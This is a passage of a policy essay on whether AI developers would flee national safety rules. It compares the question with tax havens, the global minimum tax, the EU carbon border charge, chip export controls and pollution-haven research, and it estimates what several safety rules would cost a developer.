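The allowance will eventually be 5% of wages plus 5% of the value of buildings and machinery. Here it is $2 million, so the top-up is 5% of $318 million, or $15.9 million. Governments can claim that money in a fixed order:

1. H can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If H doesn't, A can collect it from the parent company.
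3. If A doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it from the affiliates there.

A low-tax country can't prevent other governments from charging a top-up tax on a multinational's profits there, so it has a reason to collect the tax itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals from 2025. Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates adopted domestic top-up taxes.

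The minimum tax makes profit shifting less attractive but does not end it. The company saves $48 million a year by booking profits in H without the top-up, and still saves $32 million with it, because A's rate is ten percentage points above the minimum. The EU Tax Observatory's 2024 report on tax evasion estimated that exemptions had roughly halved the revenue governments could expect.

#### The exemption for American groups

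The United States accepted the minimum tax in principle but never adopted the model rules, according to the law firm Fenwick. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. That June the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

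On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 governments had accepted the exemption. According to the accounting firm RSM, other countries can qualify in principle, but only the United States did at the time. The official reason, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), is that American law already taxes these groups enough.

American groups no longer face the second and third steps in the list. They still owe domestic top-up taxes where they operate (EY, 2026). If the software company were American and H had such a tax, the company would still pay H $15.9 million. If H had none, no other country could collect the money under the global rules. The United States has a minimum tax on foreign profits, but it pools profits across countries, so high taxes in Germany can make up for low taxes in a haven.

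Havens therefore have a new reason to scrap their domestic top-up taxes, at least for American multinationals. This could open a large gap in the agreement, since those companies account for about half of the profits in havens. But havens that keep their top-up taxes still collect them from American multinationals, so the exemption has not yet undone the whole agreement.

### The EU's carbon border charge

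Unlike a tax on wealth or profit, a safety rule restricts how a company makes something. The closest precedent is the EU's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods.

European steelmakers have to pay for their carbon emissions. A company could avoid this by making steel in a country without a carbon price and shipping it to Germany. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a matching charge:

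charge = emissions from production × (EU carbon price − carbon price paid abroad).

If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes €160. If the steelmaker has already paid €30 per tonne at home, the importer owes only €100. A foreign government can therefore keep the money by charging its own steelmakers, just as Florida could keep its estate tax. In 2025 Turkey passed a climate law that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. Both also had domestic reasons, so it is hard to know how much the European charge contributed.

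The EU adopted its emissions charge on imports without asking exporting countries for their consent. For factories it can't inspect, it lets importers use a factory's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise it applies a default figure, set high enough that a clean factory gains by letting a verifier in.

Nobody can yet measure how well the charge prevents leakage. The EU is phasing it in until 2034. Importers owe payment for only a few percent of the emissions for 2026, and they won't buy the first certificates until February 2027.

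One likely problem with the EU's carbon border charge is that a foreign steelmaker with a clean plant and a dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, leaving its total emissions unchanged. An AI developer could similarly sell a carefully tested model in Europe and an untested one everywhere else. Large trading partners may also win exceptions. In an August 2025 trade statement, the EU promised the United States more flexibility in how it applies the charge.

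### Why some agreements worked

The backstops worked because each relied on something people and companies could not easily take with them. A billionaire who moved to Florida still owed federal tax, and a steelmaker that moved to Turkey still wanted German customers. The backstops did not require a haven's consent. Once one was in place, the haven could keep the revenue only by matching the rule, as Florida, Madrid and Bermuda all did.

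Agreements that depend on every haven's consent are fragile if moving is cheap. Suppose ten havens hold $100 billion each and nine agree to report their customers. If it costs almost nothing to transfer money, the tenth could end up with most of the $1 trillion. A tenth country couldn't take over steel production as easily, because it would first have to build the steelworks.

In this respect, training AI is much more like making steel. A small country outside an agreement has very little to offer a developer if it has no spare power and cannot get chips. An AI agreement could therefore succeed with far fewer members than one on bank accounts, provided they include the countries that matter. An agreement among every country except China would cover about 90% of the world's AI compute, while one without the United States would cover at most 28%.

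A large country that refuses to join is also much harder to pressure. The G20 could threaten Guernsey with sanctions, but no group of countries was willing to do the same to the United States. The United States threatened the other countries over the minimum tax and won an exemption.

An agreement can still work when a large country stays out. Denmark closed most of its offshore tax gap even though the United States did not join, because most wealthy Danes did not move their money there in response. Frontier AI developers differ because most of their computers are already in the United States.

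The second half of premise 6 is therefore too pessimistic about taxes. Governments have made flight much less rewarding without universal agreement. Whether they can do the same for AI depends on finding a backstop that a developer could not escape by moving.

### Possible backstops for AI

#### Joint controls on chips

Several governments already coordinate their controls on AI hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the machines used to make them. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan also sell such machines, so China could have bought from them instead. In 2023 both countries adopted similar controls. Three governments were enough because so few companies make these machines.

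Chipmaking machines and chips still reached China while governments were negotiating the controls and afterwards. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines, and in early 2024 China accounted for almost half of the Dutch supplier ASML's machine sales. Smugglers have also brought chips into China.

In December 2024, the United States extended its authority over foreign products made with American technology, but it exempted countries with equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. An ally could therefore run its own controls or have American ones imposed on its companies, roughly the choice Congress gave Florida.

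These chip controls exist to limit China's capabilities, and they don't require anyone to train models safely. But the governments that impose them could also refuse chips to any country that lets developers train frontier models without agreed safety tests. That country could not veto the decision, and a developer there would soon fall behind without new chips.

The weakness of using chip controls as a backstop is that the United States would have to take part. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that earlier controls had kept out. If American leaders can relax the controls for a rival, the other members can't count on them to maintain a backstop for safety. And if developers were fleeing to the United States from stricter rules elsewhere, the US government would have little reason to withhold chips from its own companies. The Netherlands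 could in theory refuse to supply the machines used to make their chips, but that would hurt the world's chip supply and take years to have its full effect.

#### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a broader scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would set minimum standards for AI regulation, check whether each country's government enforces them, and certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

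The United States already does something similar with aviation. Its regulator rates how well other governments supervise their airlines. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and until 2023 no Mexican airline could add flights to the United States, however safe its own planes were. This gave every Mexican airline a reason to want better government supervision.

Trade restrictions would be the fallback for AI. Suppose a country sells $20 billion of software and other AI-related products a year to members, and a developer fleeing regulation would bring it $3 billion. If accepting the developer meant losing its certificate, the country would lose money. A country that sold only $1 billion to members might accept the developer anyway, and members would then have to rely on withholding chips.

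Certifying countries also helps with models that a developer never sells. A rule based on sales may not reach a secret model in a foreign laboratory, but a certified government would have to supervise that laboratory or risk its other exports. Inspectors would still have to find out what the laboratory was doing. One solution, based on the EU's treatment of carbon, is to assume the worst about any country that refuses inspection.

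The import ban would be much harder to enforce now than it seemed in 2023. AI now writes a large share of the world's software and helps design many other goods, so officials would struggle to show that a product had no link to an uncertified country. They could apply the ban only to AI models and services, which are easier to identify, but the haven would then lose less trade.

The scheme would also face the problem that weakened the minimum tax. If the United States failed to qualify, the EU would have to stop buying American AI, even though American companies supply most of its cloud computing. Members might well exempt American AI instead, as they exempted American multinationals from the tax.

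#### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the newest proposal. He first suggested a global AI agreement in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to agree while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

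The announcement names no penalty for a country that refuses to join or a developer that moves to one. When the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions, it had promises from all of them within five days. This suggests it could threaten AI havens in the same way, for instance with the loss of chips or customers.

But the havens of 2009 were mostly small and outside the G20, whereas the United States and China are members. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block the agreement or insist on weakening it. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a report by Politico, describes American reservations and Chinese ambitions as obstacles and calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the United States would have very little of the world's compute, but it could still make safety tests a condition of selling AI to its members' residents.

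An agreement's standards matter as much as the number of signatures. In 2009, tax havens met their treaty target by signing treaties with one another. If an AI compact only requires governments to have a reporting law, some will pass one and never enforce it.

The Isle of Man case suggests that reports are least reliable when they come from firms under the customer's control. Most frontier developers rent their chips, so governments could require the cloud companies to report large training runs. This would work less well for developers such as Google that own their data centres, so inspectors would have to check their facilities directly.

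Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The successful backstops began with a domestic law. Congress had an estate tax before it offered the states a credit, and the EU had priced carbon at home for more than two decades before it charged importers. Without a safety law that binds developers at home, Britain has no rule to extend to foreign developers that sell there.

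## How a safety rule differs from a wealth tax in burden and in damage

Even if developers could leave, would escape a safety rule by leaving, and had a haven willing to take them, it would not follow that safety rules will fail or backfire (premise 7). A developer has little reason to leave if the rule burdens it very little, and a rule can still provide most of its safety benefit after one developer has left.

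### What three safety rules would cost

We can compare a wealth tax with a safety rule by the share of the owner's yearly return that each one takes. A 1% wealth tax in Sweden took about 24% of that return. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is the share of yearly profit that a rule removes.

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. It keeps 40% of this, or about $27 billion, after the cost of serving its customers. That amount is treated as profit in this example, although the developer must also pay for research out of it. Its revenue doubles every year as long as it keeps releasing better models.

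#### A disclosure duty

Supporters and critics of regulation have both produced low estimates of the cost of testing and reporting rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which argued for stricter rules, put the cost at about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations. That would pay for five extra staff for about five months, an outside evaluation and the paperwork, and it was 0.07% of the €2 billion investment in the model. Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) argued against the RAISE Act but estimated that compliance would take a developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $840,000.

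Neither estimate is reliable, because The Future Society worked from a draft of the AI Act and Rinehart asked language models to read a bill that New York later amended. Official figures may be too low. In AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, two language models estimated that a Californian rule would take 400 to 580 hours, while officials expected 120.

If the true cost is ten times The Future Society's estimate and the developer releases six models a year, the developer pays roughly $100 million a year, or 0.15% of its revenue and 0.4% of its profit. The cost may fall because AI can do some of the paperwork. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that legislatures could pass rules that take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them.

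A developer that disliked a disclosure law could also just break it. New York will start enforcing the RAISE Act in January 2027, with penalties of at most $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. One violation a month would cost at most $12 million a year, far less than it would cost to move a laboratory.

#### A three-month wait for approval

OpenAI has already been through a shorter wait. In mid-June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved companies, about 20 according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The Commerce Department then cleared a wide release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026). The restriction lasted less than a month,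 under a third of a three-month wait.

If every model comes out three months late, the developer's revenue is always what it would otherwise have been three months earlier. With revenue doubling every year,

revenue with the delay ÷ revenue without it = 2^(−3/12) = 0.84.

The developer loses 16% of its revenue, or about $11 billion a year at its current size, and 16% of its profit, assuming that customers wait. If rivals that the rule doesn't cover take a quarter of the remaining revenue, the total revenue loss is 37%.

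Delays to internal use could be worse. Hashim and colleagues describe how the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. Developers increasingly use each model to help build the next. If a new generation normally takes six months and each one has to wait another three before anyone in the company can use it, the developer gets through four generations instead of six in three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

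#### A halt to training

A developer barred from training new models can keep selling its old ones, but customers will gradually switch to foreign rivals with better ones. Suppose its revenue halves each year instead of doubling. After one year it earns $34 billion instead of $136 billion, or 75% less. After two years it earns 94% less than it would have.

During a halt, a developer would still have to pay for the computing capacity it had reserved. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, a small fraction of its commitments. A long halt in one country could bankrupt a company in that position unless it resold most of the capacity.

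A worldwide halt would do less damage to each developer because no rival could overtake it. If a developer's revenue stopped growing, it would be 50% below its expected level after a year. That is still a large loss, but the developer could not avoid it by moving.

### Where the migration studies apply

The table puts these costs next to the tax changes in "How many wealthy people left", all converted at the Swedish return of 4.2%.

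| Change | Share of yearly return affected |
|---|---|
| **Disclosure duty** | **0.4%** |
| French tax rise of 2013 | 3.3% |
| Norway's wealth tax rise of 2022 (0.25 points) | 6% |
| Repeal of Sweden's wealth tax (0.5 points on average) | 12% |
| **Three-month approval delay** | **16%** |
| Denmark's first cut in its top rate (1.2 points) | 29% |
| **The same delay if rivals take a quarter of the remaining revenue** | **37%** |
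| **Halt to training, after one year** | **75%** |
| **Halt to training, after two years** | **94%** |

The disclosure duty is equivalent to a wealth tax of about 0.015%, which is far smaller than any of the tax changes. Even if developers reacted as strongly as very rich Norwegians did in 2022, a country with five frontier developers would lose one about every 130 years.

The approval delay is equivalent to a wealth tax of about 0.67%, which is within the range that economists have studied, but their results differ too much to be of much use. One of the five developers would leave about every three years at the Norwegian rate of response, but less than once every 170 years at the Swedish rate. Both rates are also averages over thousands of households, and one board of directors could easily decide differently.

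The migration studies provide no estimate of how developers would respond to a halt to training. None of them covered a tax that took three-quarters of the return on wealth, let alone nearly all of it. Multiplying the Norwegian response by ten or more would be a guess, because people who tolerate a moderate loss may all leave at once when a larger one threatens to ruin them. Whether developers would flee a halt depends mostly on whether they could get chips, staff and customers elsewhere.

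### What one departure costs

Tax revenue is the sum of what each taxpayer pays, so if 50 taxpayers pay $10 million each and one leaves, the government loses 2% of the revenue. It loses somewhat more if the one who leaves is richer than average or also paid a lot of income tax, but the other 49 payments are worth as much as before.

Safety can be different. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several kinds of public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. With n people contributing amounts x₁ to xₙ, the total is

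- summed: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest-link: the smallest of the contributions
- best-shot: the largest of the contributions.

If each landowner on an island builds one stretch of the flood wall around it, the wall is a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in at the lowest point however high the rest is. A cure for a disease is closer to a best-shot good, because only one laboratory needs to succeed.

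Suppose a country has 50 AI developers, and one moves abroad and ignores the safety rule. The cost of its departure depends on what the rule was for. Three possible aims are:

- **Less fraud.** Each developer's models help criminals steal $10 million a year, and the rule cuts this to $2 million.
- **Fewer accidents.** Each developer has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident, and the rule cuts this to 0.001%.
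- **Keeping a capability secret.** Any of the developers could publish a model that helps terrorists design a virus. The rule forbids this, and the developer that leaves publishes one.

| | No rule | Rule, all 50 stay | Rule, one leaves | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax revenue, for comparison | $0 | $500 million | $490 million | 2% |
| Yearly losses to fraud | $500 million | $100 million | $108 million | 2% |
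| Yearly chance of a catastrophic accident | 4.9% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 2% |
| Can terrorists get the model? | Yes | No | Yes | 100% |

In the last case, one developer's departure defeats the rule completely, even if the other 49 are careful. But the same departure reduces the benefit by only 2% when the aim is to reduce fraud or accidents.

Whether to have the rule depends on how the danger with it compares with the danger without it. One departure tripled the danger, from 0.05% to 0.15%, but without the rule the danger would be more than 30 times as high. Opponents of the rule can correctly cite the tripling, but both of those percentages are for the danger with the rule in place.

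The loss would be bigger if there were fewer developers or if the one that left were more dangerous. If there were only five equally risky developers, one departure would remove 20% of the benefit. If one of the 50 were ten times as likely as each of the others to cause an accident, its departure would remove about 17%. Such a developer may also be especially likely to leave, because a rule costs the most for a company that would have to change the most to comply. A developer that already runs the required tests would save little by leaving.

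### How often safety depends on the least careful developer

The weakest-link case is the best argument that a few departures could ruin a safety rule, but it holds only if the developer that leaves can do the harm. A developer cut off from new chips would fall behind (see "How far compute can move"), and its outdated models may not be able to design a virus.

Falling behind only delays a developer, though. Suppose a dangerous capability takes four times as much computing power as the developer has, and better training methods halve the requirement every six months. The developer can then build a model with that capability after a year. The delay does little good unless governments use it to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

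The argument is also awkward for people who use it to predict flight. If safety depends entirely on the least careful developer in the world, a departure matters only if the developer that leaves becomes less careful than every capable developer already abroad. A national rule would fail even if nobody could move, as long as one capable foreign company was careless. An exit barrier would not solve this problem, because the rule would still cover only one country. Anthropic's prospectus describes a similar problem with competitors that are already abroad. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, the company warns that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster.

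Many goals fall between those that depend on the sum of all contributions and those that depend only on the lowest one. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, for which raising the lowest contribution helps most but the others also count. Hirshleifer's weakest link is the extreme case. Protecting model weights from thieves may be a weaker-link good, because a thief will try the worst-protected company first but still gains something by robbing a second one with a better model.

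One advantage of weakest-link goods is that people are less tempted to leave the work to others. Even if everyone else has built a high wall, one landowner's low wall lets the sea flood the whole island. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be rarest for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

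That result is only moderately encouraging for AI. A landowner who neglects his wall gets flooded too, but a small country that hosts a careless developer suffers only a tiny part of the worldwide harm. Also, once one stretch of wall is low, nobody gains by building the others high, so one developer's departure could lead other governments to relax their rules. They would not have this reason if safety were a summed good, because each government's effort would still reduce the harm.

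### Did factories flee environmental rules?

Environmental rules resemble AI safety rules more than wealth taxes do, because they also restrict how companies make things. Economists call a country whose weak rules attract dirty industries a pollution haven.

In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier tested whether pollution rules pushed American manufacturing abroad. They compared what each of 382 industries spent on controlling pollution between 1978 and 1992 with its net imports (American imports of its products minus exports). If the rules were pushing production abroad, net imports should have risen most in the industries whose pollution costs rose most. They allowed for tariffs, each industry's use of skilled labour and capital, and lasting differences between industries.

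On average, a 10% increase in an industry's pollution costs went with only a 0.4% increase in its net imports, which could easily have been chance. But the results varied widely around that average.

| Type of trade or industry | Rise in net imports when pollution costs rise 10% |
|---|---|
| All industries and countries | 0.4% (not statistically significant) |
| Trade with countries outside the OECD, mostly poorer ones | 2% |
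| Industries that are hard to move | 0.4% |
| Industries that are easy to move | 3.2% |

Ederington and colleagues measured how hard an industry was to move by the cost of transporting its products, the cost of its buildings relative to its sales, and how closely its companies clustered together. When they included all three measures together, only building costs had a statistically significant effect. Cement works and pulp mills had some of the highest building costs, while book publishers and bicycle makers had some of the lowest.

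The industries that polluted most also tended to be the hardest to move, so the average is a misleading guide to other kinds of regulation. Heavily regulated industries stayed in 15 years of American data, but this does not show that companies in general do not flee regulation. A cement works may stay because moving it would be very expensive, and a more mobile industry might have left under the same rules.

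AI resembles both types of industry. A data centre is expensive and hard to move, like a cement works, and researchers gain from working near one another. But a finished model costs almost nothing to deliver to a customer on another continent. If building costs matter as much for AI as they did for manufacturing, a modest rule should cause little training to relocate. The comparison is less reassuring for new capacity, because a fast-growing developer soon has to pay for new buildings wherever it operates.

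#### Why the effect is hard to find

Levinson and Taylor note in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect* that researchers often explained the weak results by the small share of most companies' costs that goes to pollution control. In the data that Ederington and colleagues used, pollution control averaged about 1% of the cost of materials. If small costs were the whole explanation, industries with high pollution costs should have reacted more strongly than others. If anything, they reacted less, and most of the difference disappeared once Ederington and colleagues accounted for how hard each industry was to move.

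So a small cost does not guarantee that companies will stay. But the disclosure duty in the example above costs only 0.15% of revenue, and few industries would rebuild a factory abroad to save that.

Another difficulty is that governments choose their rules partly with trade in mind. If they regulate industries lightly when foreign competition is strong, light rules will coincide with high imports, and strict rules will look harmless. Ederington and colleagues cite two studies, one of them an earlier version of Levinson and Taylor's, that allowed for this and found larger effects. AI developers who win lighter rules by threatening to leave distort the record of AI regulation in a similar way.

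*Pollution Havens* (2022) reviews four studies of how American environmental policy affects trade, including those by Ederington and colleagues and by Levinson and Taylor. All four found that stricter policy raised net imports, but none looked at how much foreign production or pollution rose as a result, or where. Higher net imports may mean that an American company opened a plant in Mexico or that a Mexican competitor won its customers. A government regulating AI would want to know which kind of shift had happened, because a licence for moving model weights abroad could stop a developer from relocating but could not stop a foreign competitor from winning its customers. A rule on local sales, like the EU's carbon border charge, could cover both.

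These studies therefore support a modest version of the prediction. Rules push some production abroad, especially where moving is cheap and the destination has weaker standards. But even in the mobile industries, the effect was far too small to cancel the rules' benefits at home. Ederington and colleagues thought the same reasoning should apply to other regulation, such as health and safety standards, but their data cover only rising pollution costs, not a ban on an industry's main activity. Their data therefore help as little as the wealth tax studies in predicting how AI developers would respond to a halt in training.

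### Can a safety rule attract developers?

Supporters of regulation reply that good rules can also give developers a reason to stay. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that a developer feels pressure to skip safety steps when its competitors do. A minimum standard removes some of that pressure, so a careful developer could prefer a place that has one. This works only if the standard covers the developer's competitors. A developer that moved to New York would gain no protection from a careless rival in Texas unless the rival had to meet the same standard to sell in New York.

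Representative Jay Obernolte made a different argument for the original FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and transparency. He said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both politicians were promoting their own bills, and neither statement is evidence that a developer has chosen a location because of its rules.

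There is better evidence that unclear rules burden developers. The executive order of June 2026 gave the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless held GPT-5.6 back until the Commerce Department cleared it. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. So a developer in the United States can face delays and new duties even though Congress has passed none of the three main bills.

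Anthropic lists this kind of uncertainty as a risk to its business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that its prospectus mentions possible revenue losses, disruption and harm to its reputation from the government's actions and attitudes towards it. The June order that cut off its foreign users is an example of such disruption.

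Such a risk can cost more than a disclosure law. Suppose the developer with $68 billion in revenue earns 40% of it abroad, and each year there is a one in ten chance that a sudden order cuts off its foreign customers for a month. Its expected loss of revenue is

$68 billion × 40% × 1/12 × 10% = $227 million a year.

At a 40% margin, that is about $91 million in profit, nearly as much as the $100 million the developer would spend on disclosure. The developer would also lose some customers permanently, because a business that depends on a model cannot easily go a month without it. A country with clear rules and no sudden orders could therefore be cheaper for this developer than one with no safety law. Austria made Anthropic a similar offer, but the company stayed in San Francisco.

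A new safety law might not remove the uncertainty. Even if the MONITOR Act specified what a developer must do to get a model approved, the Commerce Department could still use its export powers to cut off the developer's foreign customers afterwards, unless Congress limited those powers too.
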